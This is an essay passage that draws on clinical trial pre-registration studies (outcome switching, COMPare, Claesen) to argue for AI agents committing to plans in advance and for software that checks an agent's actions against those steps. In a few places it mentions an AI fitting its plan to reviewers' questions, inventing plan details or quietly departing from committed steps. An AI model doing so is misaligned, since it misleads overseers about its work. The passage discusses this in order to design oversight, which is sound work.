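Medical researchers have decades of experience with fixing details in advance. *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (Olken, 2015) gives the example of a dishonest researcher who can examine 100 outcomes of an experiment that had no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, and the researcher can report only those. Registering the main outcome before seeing the data removes that choice, much as committing to a plan's details keeps an AI from fitting them to the reviewers' questions.

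Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all 25 later ones had:

| | Published before 2000, not registered first | Published from 2000 on, registered first |
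|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a declared main outcome, researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result, and the share of successes would have looked much as it did before.

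The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier trial was. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. For example, about 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later drugs weren't tested against other treatments more often. But the later drugs may have been less effective.

Registration also failed to stop undeclared changes to trial outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They compared each article with the last plan dated before the trial began, counting declared changes as correct, and found discrepancies in 58 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying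 so. Only 13.7% of new outcomes were declared as required. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Psychologists did no better at first. Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a badge for registering their plans. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its departures, and the other 24 failed to fully disclose at least one departure. Another 11 plans were unusable, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as the planned analysis.

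*Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial for a journal, and only a third had looked at its registered plan. The others mostly said the plan was difficult or inconvenient to get to. Unchecked plans are the easiest problem to avoid with AI, because software can compare every logged action with the committed steps while the agent works and stop it at once if it departs from them. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial and could only write to the journals afterward. The comparison will still be hard where the committed text is vague, as it was for Claesen and colleagues, who often couldn't tell whether a study had departed from its plan.

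The benefit seen in the heart trials is less certain to carry over to AI plans. Registration keeps researchers from choosing among results that already exist, and the main outcome is usually a number that anyone can look for in the article. A planner that commits first can still invent all its details, and a bad step may be hard to recognize. Trials also fix far fewer details in advance. The 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had planned an average of 1.4 main outcomes each, and researchers still lost track of them. A migration plan with 200 steps has many more details that can turn out wrong once work begins, so even an honest planner will need to amend it more often than a medical researcher amends a trial.
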